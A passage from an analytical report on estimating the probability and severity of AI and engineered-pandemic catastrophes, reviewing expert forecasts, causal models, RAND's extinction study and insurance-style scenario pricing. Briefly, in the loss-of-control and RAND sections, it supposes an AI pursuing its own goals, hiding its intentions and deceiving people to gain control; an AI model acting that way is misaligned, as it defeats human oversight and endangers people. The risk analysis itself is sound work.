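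The mechanism of contagion is more likely to carry over. Cases of an engineered disease that spreads from person to person would also multiply, so small differences in how easily it spreads could lead to very large differences in deaths. This is a reason to expect a wide range of outcomes, but it isn't enough to estimate an exponent or a frequency.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Without a useful record, analysts have to calculate the probability from a theory or model, and may then report a very small number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a number is only the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is:

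P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X means the catastrophe happens, A means the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". The first half of the formula covers the case where the analysts are right, and the second half covers the case where they have made a serious mistake.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of error alone adds a one in a million chance of catastrophe. The total is about a thousand times the reported figure.

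Ord and colleagues' main real-world example is a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Some people feared that it could produce a form of "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists used an argument with about 30 steps to calculate that the chance of this was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, roughly 1.5 million times the risk they calculated.

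The 0.3% is the chance of a mistake, and most mistakes would not mean that the Earth was in danger. The chance of disaster is that figure multiplied by the probability of disaster given a mistake, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest term to estimate. Their argument shows that the reported number was too precise, but a better number would require some judgement about that term.

The physicists' safety argument did have a flaw. They had reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space without destroying the Moon or the stars. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people can only live on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. After correcting for this, they still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year.

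For moderate probabilities, an error in the estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more. Critics also worry that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that with no plausible way for the pencil to cause a disaster, not dropping it seems equally likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out. This answer depends heavily on what counts as plausible, and people disagree about that in the case of AI.

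Analysts can reduce the problem by using several independent arguments. A later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, did this to address the fear that the collider might create a black hole. It gave theoretical reasons why any black hole would disappear and why a stable one should not be electrically neutral, and evidence from old stars that even a stable, neutral one would grow too slowly to matter. All three arguments would have to be wrong for there to be any danger. A single extremely small figure deserves less trust. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the study, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40, but no chain of human reasoning is anywhere near that reliable.

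The same formula applies when a government excludes risks below 1 in 100,000 a year. Suppose analysts put the annual chance of an engineered pandemic at one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that their analysis is badly wrong and, if it is, the true chance is 1 in 1,000. The combined chance is about 1 in 20,000, which is above the threshold, so officials would include the risk. If the true chance in that case were only 1 in 100,000, the combined chance would be below two in a million and officials would still exclude it. Officials therefore need to estimate how large the risk would be if the original calculation were wrong, as well as check the calculation itself.

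### Whether AI losses have a fat tail

Writers on AI safety often describe its risks as fat-tailed. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) partly bases a proposed code of research practice on this premise, and argues that good average performance can conceal rare but severe failures. Navaie's sources for that point include Cirillo and Taleb's study of epidemics. Navaie offers no data on AI losses, and says elsewhere that the field lacks the records of past failures that insurers use to calculate risks. The case for strict safety standards may still be sound, because it also rests on the possibility of irreversible harm, but it does not establish how AI losses are distributed.

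Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive a fat tail from theory. The model has one control parameter, which varies at random and might stand for computing power, a system's degree of autonomy or the strength of an attack on its safeguards. While the parameter is below a critical threshold, the AI system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. If the parameter crosses the threshold, the system jumps to a harmful state and the loss can be very large. Perrier argues that the chance of an extreme loss is therefore closely tied to the chance of crossing the threshold, and that the losses follow a Pareto-like distribution.

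Perrier's worked example does not support so general a conclusion. In it, the distance between the harmful state and the safe one grows with the square root of the parameter's excess over the threshold. If the loss is the square of that distance, one of the options Perrier gives, it is proportional to the excess. Losses then have a fat tail only if the parameter already has one. If the probability of going further past the threshold halved with each extra unit, exceeding it by 20 units would be about a million times less likely than crossing it, and extreme losses would contribute almost nothing to the total.

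The example also conflicts with the model's other assumptions. The main theorem requires losses to become enormous just above the threshold, but in the example they start near zero there and grow gradually. The equation Perrier uses also has no stable state below the threshold, so it lacks the safe state from which the system is supposed to jump. Perrier calls it a toy model and acknowledges the shortage of data. Perrier's practical suggestion, to find measurable quantities that warn of sudden changes and keep them well away from dangerous levels, is sensible whether or not losses have a fat tail. But nobody has identified such a quantity for loss of control, and the model contains no measurements of real AI systems.

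Other reasons to suspect a fat tail are more direct. Millions of people may use copies of the same model, so one fault could cause failures in many places at once. An AI system that could copy itself or recruit other systems might also spread somewhat like a disease. However, people could shut down a faulty model everywhere at once, which is impossible with a virus.

Better incident records would still leave the tail exponent uncertain. Suppose officials had records of 100 AI disasters, each with more than 1,000 deaths, and estimated an exponent of 1.1. The usual standard error is the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events, which here is 0.11, so values from about 0.9 to 1.3 would all be plausible. With deaths limited to 8 billion, events above a million deaths could then account for about 10% to more than three-quarters of the expected loss. This assumes that all 100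 disasters came from the same distribution, which is unlikely when developers replace their models every few months.

Loss of control might not follow a smooth curve. If people can contain every AI system up to some level of capability and none above it, there could be many minor incidents and then a catastrophe, with little in between. A curve fitted to the minor incidents would not predict the catastrophe. Any claim that AI losses have a fat tail or a thin one is therefore an assumption at present, and officials would need the tail to be thin to show that leaving out the extremes makes little difference.

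## Expert forecasts of AI and engineered-pathogen catastrophes

Researchers have no record of AI catastrophes or engineered epidemics from which to estimate a frequency, so they ask for forecasts, usually from specialists or from "superforecasters", generalists who have predicted political and economic events unusually well. Officials could use these forecasts to fill gaps in a national assessment, but forecasts of the same event can differ by a factor of 100 or more.

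### How researchers obtain a probability

A forecaster needs a clearly defined event and a deadline, and the wording of the question can change the forecast. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 people who had published AI research. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of them saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad.

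Researchers then have to combine the answers. Suppose five experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The median is 1%, but the mean is about 12%, because the 50% estimate pulls it up. Either can be a fair summary, but a mean from one study is not comparable with a median from another.

Many studies add rounds of discussion, as Swiss officials do with the Delphi method. Exchanging answers and reasons anonymously clears up misunderstandings and stops senior people from dominating, but a group can still converge on a mistake.

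Researchers can check who forecasts well on ordinary questions. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million. If the disaster doesn't happen, the first scores 0.0001 and the second almost exactly zero, so their scores barely differ even though one forecast was 10,000 times the other.

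A forecaster could have an excellent record and still enormously overestimate the risk of rare disasters, without anyone being able to tell. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. To be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster come out ahead, a judge would need about a trillion forecasts from each under the Brier score, or about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

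### A survey of 24 AI risks

Alexander Saeri, Jess Graham and colleagues used the Delphi method for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which they published in June 2026. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

For each risk, the experts answered the question "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" between 2025 and 2030 by dividing 100 points among five levels. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below. MIT FutureTech published the question and the full scale.

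| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1–99 deaths | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
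| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The experts estimated the risks under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies continue their current practices but add no new measures against AI risks. On average, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm here. Under "pragmatic mitigations", governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. The experts' average estimates were still above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24.

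| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Cyber attacks, weapons and mass harm | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |

Loss of control fits best under "AI pursuing its own goals", although it could also come under dangerous capabilities. The study gives no separate estimate for engineered pathogens because they fall partly under dangerous capabilities and partly under weapons, along with malware and autonomous drones.

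These percentages should not be added together, because the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the risks are correlated. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If a single event caused all the catastrophes in the table, the chance would equal the table's highest figure, about 22%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined chance, and they expect the risks to be correlated.

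The averages are means, so a minority of very worried experts could have raised them considerably. For example, one expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of causing catastrophic harm. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the catastrophic end of the scale.

The way Saeri and colleagues recruited participants may also have raised the figures. They invited 826 people directly or through other participants, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other participants came through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications, and they rated only the risks they said they knew about. People who specialise in a danger probably consider it serious, and people who consider it serious are more likely to answer a long survey about it. The researchers acknowledge both problems.

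### Deaths and dollars in one category

The scale counts both a million deaths and a $100 billion loss as catastrophic, which makes one death equivalent to $100,000, but rich countries' governments typically use figures in the millions of dollars per death when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Experts were to choose the level for the worst kind of harm when several were possible, so a large enough financial loss was catastrophic even if nobody died.

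Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from the $10 billion used in the pilot because some estimates already put the damage from certain risks above that. The change left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level, and one expert asked where to put them.

The $100 billion threshold is low because losses can build up across the world over five years. It averages $20 billion a year, or roughly 0.02% of world output. Some experts apparently made this calculation, because they wrote that fraud and cyber attacks involving AI had already passed a catastrophic threshold of "$20b per year". Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future where most people were better off.

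Experts gave only one set of points for each risk, so their estimates don't separate deaths from financial losses. The comments that Saeri and colleagues published are a selection and cannot show how many experts reasoned this way, but the ranking supports the same interpretation. Experts gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing catastrophic harm even with precautions, and false information a 13% chance under business as usual. Most experts probably did not expect either to kill a million people by 2030, so financial and social damage probably accounts for most of each figure.

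Deaths may matter more in the ratings for dangerous capabilities and for AI pursuing its own goals. One expert described an AI that creates a lethal virus during laboratory work, and others described long attacks on power or water systems. But an attack on a power grid could easily cost $100 billion without killing a million people, so even these ratings are not estimates of mass death.

Saeri and colleagues say their results agree to within a factor of ten with public forecasting platforms. The forecast they cite, from the website Metaculus, is about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, so the agreement is little evidence about the chance of a million deaths. They also mention forecasting tournaments whose participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Those participants were estimating the chance of about 800 million deaths, the usual threshold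 for a global catastrophe. The tournament figures are therefore the better guide to whether a national assessment is missing a global catastrophe. The Delphi study's highest figure is at least 60 times as high as any of them.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The best-known attempt to settle such disagreements is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts, superforecasters and others spent months making forecasts and trying to change each other's minds. Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored for decades, so the organisers rewarded people for correctly predicting what other forecasters would say. In earlier trials on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, this method had worked about as well as ordinary scoring.

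The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Forecasts also varied widely within the groups. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

Discussion did little to close the gap. The organisers, quoted by Narayanan and Kapoor, wrote that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants and despite cash rewards for persuasion. A follow-up study found that much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

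Neither median represents the tournament's forecasters as a whole. Saeri and colleagues write that the forecasters estimated roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI, but that is the experts' median, which is about eight times the superforecasters'. AI systems have also improved a great deal since 2022, so the participants might well give different answers now.

Estimates for engineered pathogens are just as hard to reconcile. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins compare an analysis by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, which rates extinction as extremely unlikely, with Toby Ord's estimate that the existential risk this century is up to 1 in 30. The estimates differ partly because Ord's definition of existential risk includes more than extinction.

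### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

Forecasts are more informative for smaller events in the near future. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the chance of such an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%.

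They also asked how this would change if AI models gained particular abilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the results, reports that the median rises from 0.3% to 1.5% a year if a model matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Over five years, these annual risks come to about 1.5% and 7%, which score 3 and 4 for likelihood on the British scale.

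Most participants expected that models would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. If the specialists' conditional forecast was right, the risk had already risen fivefold.

Specialists thought that safeguards could prevent most of the increase. The median specialist put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. The first was that developers would keep their most advanced models private and make their restrictions hard to get around. The second was that companies selling synthetic genetic material would have to screen customers and orders. Governments can use such forecasts to estimate how much a policy might reduce the risk. But a single developer that released a comparable model for anyone to download would undo part of the first safeguard.

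A later experiment tested one of the assumptions behind these forecasts. Active Site, a nonprofit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had only the internet, while the other also had AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. In the internet group, 6.6% completed all three main tasks, compared with 5.2% in the AI group. The difference was not statistically significant.

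Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict these results.

| Median prediction | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst, possibly because people who find a task easy forget how hard it is for beginners. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

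Before seeing the results, the 77 forecasters gave a median chance of 0.3% for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or cost at least $1 trillion. The earlier study produced the same figure, even though o3 had matched the virologists by the time of the later forecasts. The two studies used slightly different groups and definitions, but the specialists in the first may also have overestimated how much that result would change their minds.

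After the forecasters learned the trial's results, their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. They also agreed more closely about what the risk would be if AI helped novices more. Their median estimate was 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had hardly changed their estimates after months of argument, so experimental evidence seems to have changed estimates more than persuasion did.

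The reassuring result applies to novices using models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show how much a current model would help or what AI could do for a trained biologist. The forecasts also used a threshold of 100,000 deaths, while the usual threshold for a global catastrophe is about 800 million. Forecasters did not estimate how many outbreaks that pass the lower threshold would reach the higher one.

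### What forecasting records show

The superforecasters who did best on the laboratory trial did badly at forecasting AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts, published in March 2025, also underestimated progress.

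This is a reason to doubt the superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe, to the extent that those estimates depended on slow progress. Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 gave a 20% chance of extremely capable AI by 2100, and a 1.9% chance that such AI, if it arrived, would cause extinction. The combined chance of extinction is 0.38%. Raising the first figure to 80% increases it to about 1.5%, which is half of the AI experts' median. The rest of the gap would come from disagreement about what capable AI would do, which Todd did not score.

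The laboratory trial suggests that these are separate skills. Forecasters expected models to take years to match virologists on a test, but models did it far sooner. They also overestimated how much models would help beginners in a real laboratory. Someone can therefore underestimate what AI will be able to do and still overestimate its effects, so Todd's scoring does not justify raising every catastrophe estimate.

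AI systems may soon make forecasts much cheaper. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions. He lists conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash, among the remaining challenges. Governments would want to ask many questions of this kind, such as how much a safeguard would reduce a risk. A good record on elections also can't show whether a forecaster, human or AI, overestimates the chance of very rare events such as extinction.

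### Whether governments should use these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, as a car insurer does, or with a reliable theory. Astronomers can use both for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor call the AI estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" because forecasters have no comparable cases and no such theory, and so rely on personal judgement.

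They also suspect that the numbers are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. No results could expose this bias in extinction forecasts, as a few would in election forecasts.

Their main concern is legitimacy. A government that bans companies from releasing certain models places a real burden on people who may reasonably reject the forecast behind the ban, so it owes them an explanation, and a survey average is not one. Politicians may also misunderstand the figures. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%.

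One reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor also forecast an event with no precedent when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. They answer a similar objection by arguing that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for bans, but it doesn't make their prediction more reliable.

Words such as "negligible" and "unlikely" are no safer than numbers, because people understand them very differently and nobody can check afterwards whether they were right. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that giving a probability to a unique event can make sense, and they support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. They object to the quality of current extinction estimates, which could improve if researchers broke the forecasts into testable steps.

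Under the rule that Hilton described, officials who leave a risk out of an assessment are implicitly estimating its annual chance at less than 1 in 100,000. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the AI experts' median for extinction is about 1 in 2,600 a year, and the superforecasters' is about 1 in 20,000. These estimates differ by a factor of eight, but both are high enough to include the risk, and a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would be even more likely. The risk would fall below the threshold only if the superforecasters' median were more than about five times too high, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider an error of that size quite possible.

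The case for including human-caused epidemics is stronger. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, three-quarters of forecasters put the annual chance at 0.005% or more, at least five times the threshold. Those forecasts are for an outbreak with 100,000 deaths, so they support including engineered pathogens in a risk assessment but are not evidence for any particular probability of the worst outbreaks.

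Adding an entry to a register restricts nobody and costs little, so it needs much less justification than a ban on releasing models. The same forecasts are far less useful for deciding how much to spend, because they differ so widely. The AI experts' median forecast implies an average of about three million deaths a year from extinction, compared with about 400,000 for the superforecasters' median. A quarter of the superforecasters gave a probability close to zero, which would make the average number of deaths negligible.

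## Scenario and causal models where there is no track record

Two forecasters who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3% and 0.38% may disagree about whether anyone will build a dangerous system, whether people would notice in time, or how many would die. Their overall estimates don't show which. A causal model splits the event into steps, so forecasters can see where they disagree and look for evidence on each step. It can't replace missing evidence, and analysts can badly distort the answer if they combine the steps wrongly.

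### Multiplying the steps

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts broke a reactor disaster down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. If a catastrophe requires four steps, A to D, the calculation is:

P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A, B and C)

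Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Step A might be that someone creates a dangerous organism or AI system, B that its safeguards fail, C that people fail to contain it locally, and D that it does enormous damage worldwide. If analysts give each step a 10% chance over five years, the chance of catastrophe is 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000.

Suppose the analysts are 90% confident that each of those figures lies between about 3% and 32%. Multiplying the four lowest values gives about one in a million, and the four highest about 1 in 100. But if the errors are unrelated, the four estimates will rarely all be that far off in the same direction. Analysts therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each step from its range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times.

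The errors may also have a common cause. For example, analysts who underestimate how quickly AI is improving will probably set the probabilities of several steps too low. The table shows the two extremes, assuming that each estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and cannot exceed 100%.

| Errors in the four estimates | Middle 90% of results | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 3,800 |
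| All in the same direction | 1 in a million to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 250 |

The median is the same in both rows, but the average is 15 times higher in the second because a few very high results raise it. Expected loss depends on the average. On the British scale, the second average would move the risk from a likelihood score of 1 to 2, even though the best guess for each step is the same.

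### When one failure makes the next more likely

A more basic mistake is to estimate each step on its own. Suppose each of the four failures has a 10% chance when considered separately, but the same weakness tends to cause all of them, so that each later failure has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The correct answer is then:

10% × 50% × 50% × 50% = 1.25%

An analyst who multiplied the four separate figures would get 0.01%, which is 125 times too low. If the first failure instead alerts people and cuts the chance of each later one to 5%, the true figure is about 0.001%, and the analyst's answer is eight times too high.

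According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models of AI risk assume that their inputs are independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". An AI system that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. But modelling these connections quickly becomes difficult, because going from five inputs to ten raises the number of possible pairs from 10 to 45, and analysts would have to estimate the connection within each pair with very little data. This is a good reason to use fewer steps, even if the model looks less realistic.

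Each chain also describes only one route to disaster. Analysts have to add the probabilities of the other routes, allowing for any overlap, and they won't have thought of every route. Participants in the workshop behind the paper concluded that many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can justify adding a risk to a register, but it can't show that the risk is small enough to leave out.

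### The dispute over laboratory accidents

Researchers have used this kind of calculation for biological accidents, where records exist for some of the steps. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk from experiments that create highly transmissible and deadly strains of influenza. American high-security laboratories working with dangerous pathogens had recorded four staff infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year for each laboratory. In models, an infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting a worldwide outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% a year that a laboratory doing this work causes a pandemic, which would kill 1.4 billion people in Lipsitch and Inglesby's worst case.

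At those rates, ten laboratories working for ten years would have about a 1% to 10% chance of causing a pandemic between them.

Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist whose own influenza experiments helped start the debate, replied in 2015 that records from other laboratories were of little use for judging the risk in his. His staff had additional containment equipment, vaccines and quarantine arrangements. After allowing for these, he expected an accident of this kind less than once in 33 billion years.

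Fouchier had a fair point that an average laboratory is a poor guide to an unusually careful one. The average is also uncertain, because it is based on only four infections and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.5%. But a figure as low as Fouchier's is credible only if several protections almost never fail together. A worker who doesn't notice an exposure won't report it, take antiviral drugs or go into quarantine, so one failure can defeat three safeguards. Ord and colleagues' argument about particle colliders applies here too, because the chance that somebody has overlooked such a connection is far larger than Fouchier's figure.

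Neither estimate covers laboratory work in general or deliberate releases. The calculation did show that the two sides disagreed mainly about how often a worker in a well-run laboratory becomes infected and passes the infection on. Regulators could collect better evidence on how often workers become infected by requiring laboratories to report accidents and near misses.

### A pathway to gradual loss of control

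There are no comparable records for any of the important steps toward loss of control of AI. Chin maps pathways for six kinds of AI catastrophe without assigning a probability or severity to any of them. In the pathway for gradual loss of control, developers build AI systems that can do many kinds of work, and businesses adopt them widely. People lose their jobs, can no longer afford what they need to survive, and lose their autonomy.

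An analyst could find evidence for the early steps in data on AI use and employment. The step from losing a job to being unable to survive is much harder to estimate, because it depends on whether governments tax AI companies and support people without work. An economist who expects them to might put the probability of this step close to zero. Anyone who thinks governments would stop responding to people whose labour they no longer need would put it much higher.

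The pathway can be useful even without numbers. Chin points out that the first step would be difficult to prevent because most people want capable AI for its benefits, and that most of the protection would therefore have to come later, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. A national assessment that treated loss of control only as a technical failure would miss these measures.

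A simple chain also describes a gradual process poorly. As AI companies grow richer, they might gain influence over the rules, which would speed up adoption and make them richer still. Chin classes this risk as non-linear for similar reasons. Bayesian networks, a common way to model how some events change the probability of others, can't represent feedback loops like this one without extensions.

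Chin's historical comparison is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another helped erase almost a trillion dollars from the value of American shares. Firms had adopted automated trading over several years, but the crash took minutes, which shows that a gradual change can end in a sudden failure. The crash is weak evidence about permanent loss of control, because prices recovered within half an hour.

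### RAND's analysis of extinction

Chin's pathway for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction, and Chin notes that arguments for this danger rarely specify how people would physically die. RAND researchers tried to specify how in a 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which was separate from RAND's assessment of catastrophic risks for the US government.

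Michael Vermeer, who led the team of three, explains the method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They were sceptical of numerical forecasts, so they examined how AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate to kill everyone. They asked whether AI could succeed and left aside whether it would try.

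They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and to cause extinction, AI would have to find and kill groups that had isolated themselves. The team could not rule out extinction by pathogen, but could not say whether it was likely.

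The climate scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them could make the Earth uninhabitable. The researchers called this "a true extinction threat" in a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), but they were unsure what part AI would play.

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of causing it, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create such a system, perhaps unintentionally, but considers extinction by any of these routes immensely difficult. The four conditions are probably the most useful result for a government because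 officials can monitor some of them, for example by asking how long power stations and data centres could run without people.

The result is much less informative about global catastrophes that most people survive. Vermeer writes that a "simple global catastrophe or societal collapse" was not enough for the team's purposes, so a nuclear war that killed half of humanity would not count as extinction. An AI system also would not need to outlive its maintainers to kill a tenth of the world's population.

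The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI system in control could force some people to kill others and would have billions of years to finish. This is a reasonable objection to any conclusion based on how hard it would be to reach the last survivors. But it applies only if AI has already gained control over people, which is one of the hardest steps to estimate. The RAND exercise also depended on what three researchers could imagine. One convincing scenario would disprove their hypothesis, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

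### Pricing imagined disasters

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose that institutions continually produce such scenarios and have insurance specialists estimate each one's probability and cost. They divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that, in their phrase, God alone knows. Each new scenario moves a disaster from the third group to the second, where analysts can try to estimate its probability and cost.

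Their model is the existing US programme under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, in which insurers must estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One scenario was a car bomb that spreads radioactive material across part of Atlanta. The government specified the street corner, time, bomb size and wind direction, and asked insurers to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' injury claims.

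Carpenter and colleagues propose that one organisation write a detailed story of an AI catastrophe, including who acts, in what order, and where somebody could have prevented it. A separate group of underwriters, who price insurance, would then estimate how often such an event might happen and how much it would cost. The organisation would combine these figures with estimates for past disasters, publish the result and begin the next story. It would continue for as long as the expected benefit of another round exceeded its cost.

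If underwriters expect an event once in 500 years and a cost of $200 billion, the expected loss is $400 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who doesn't use scenarios and notices only a fraction π of the imagined risk. The analyst's error is:

(π − 1) × frequency × average cost

If the analyst notices a quarter of the risk, the error is −0.75 × $400 million, so the estimate is $300 million a year too low. This error is measured against the underwriters' figure, so it is evidence only if that figure is roughly right that scenarios improve the estimate.

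The model therefore assumes that the underwriters' mistakes cancel out on average. Suppose they assess 20 scenarios, each with a true expected loss of $10 million a year, and put every one at $50 million. Their total would be $800 million a year too high, whereas ignoring all 20 scenarios would make it only $200 million too low. Carpenter and colleagues call this danger "hyperanxiety". Their main protection is to keep the underwriters separate from the writers, so that the underwriters can give a frightening story a very low probability. This works if the underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme, but nobody has yet tested whether they do for AI.

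Three further assumptions concern the losses. The first is that disasters happen at random, so neither a recent disaster nor a long quiet period changes the odds of another. Carpenter and colleagues suggest this might fit an AI system that is hiding its intentions, since it would avoid giving any warning. But they admit that real attacks are more likely to cluster, for example after someone discovers a new technique.

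They also assume that the average loss is finite. This is true for deaths, which can't exceed the world's population, but if the tail is fat, much of the average would come from the events underwriters are least able to price. Finally, they treat the rounds as independent, although writers who have just finished a story about a power cut may well think of another.

The level of detail in a scenario also creates problems. The chance that a bomb explodes on a particular corner at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday is practically zero. Officials need the chance of any similar attack, so someone has to decide which attacks count as similar and avoid counting the same one under two scenarios. People also tend to find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, even though each added detail makes the story less likely.

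Carpenter's more recent and simpler proposal, in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026), is that the US government should extend the terrorism exercise to the most severe AI risks. Officials and insurers already know the procedure. But the Atlanta exercise covered only losses, so a direct copy would not estimate likelihood. Losses from a bomb are also easier for insurers to estimate than losses from AI, because they can look up the policies they have sold in the affected area.

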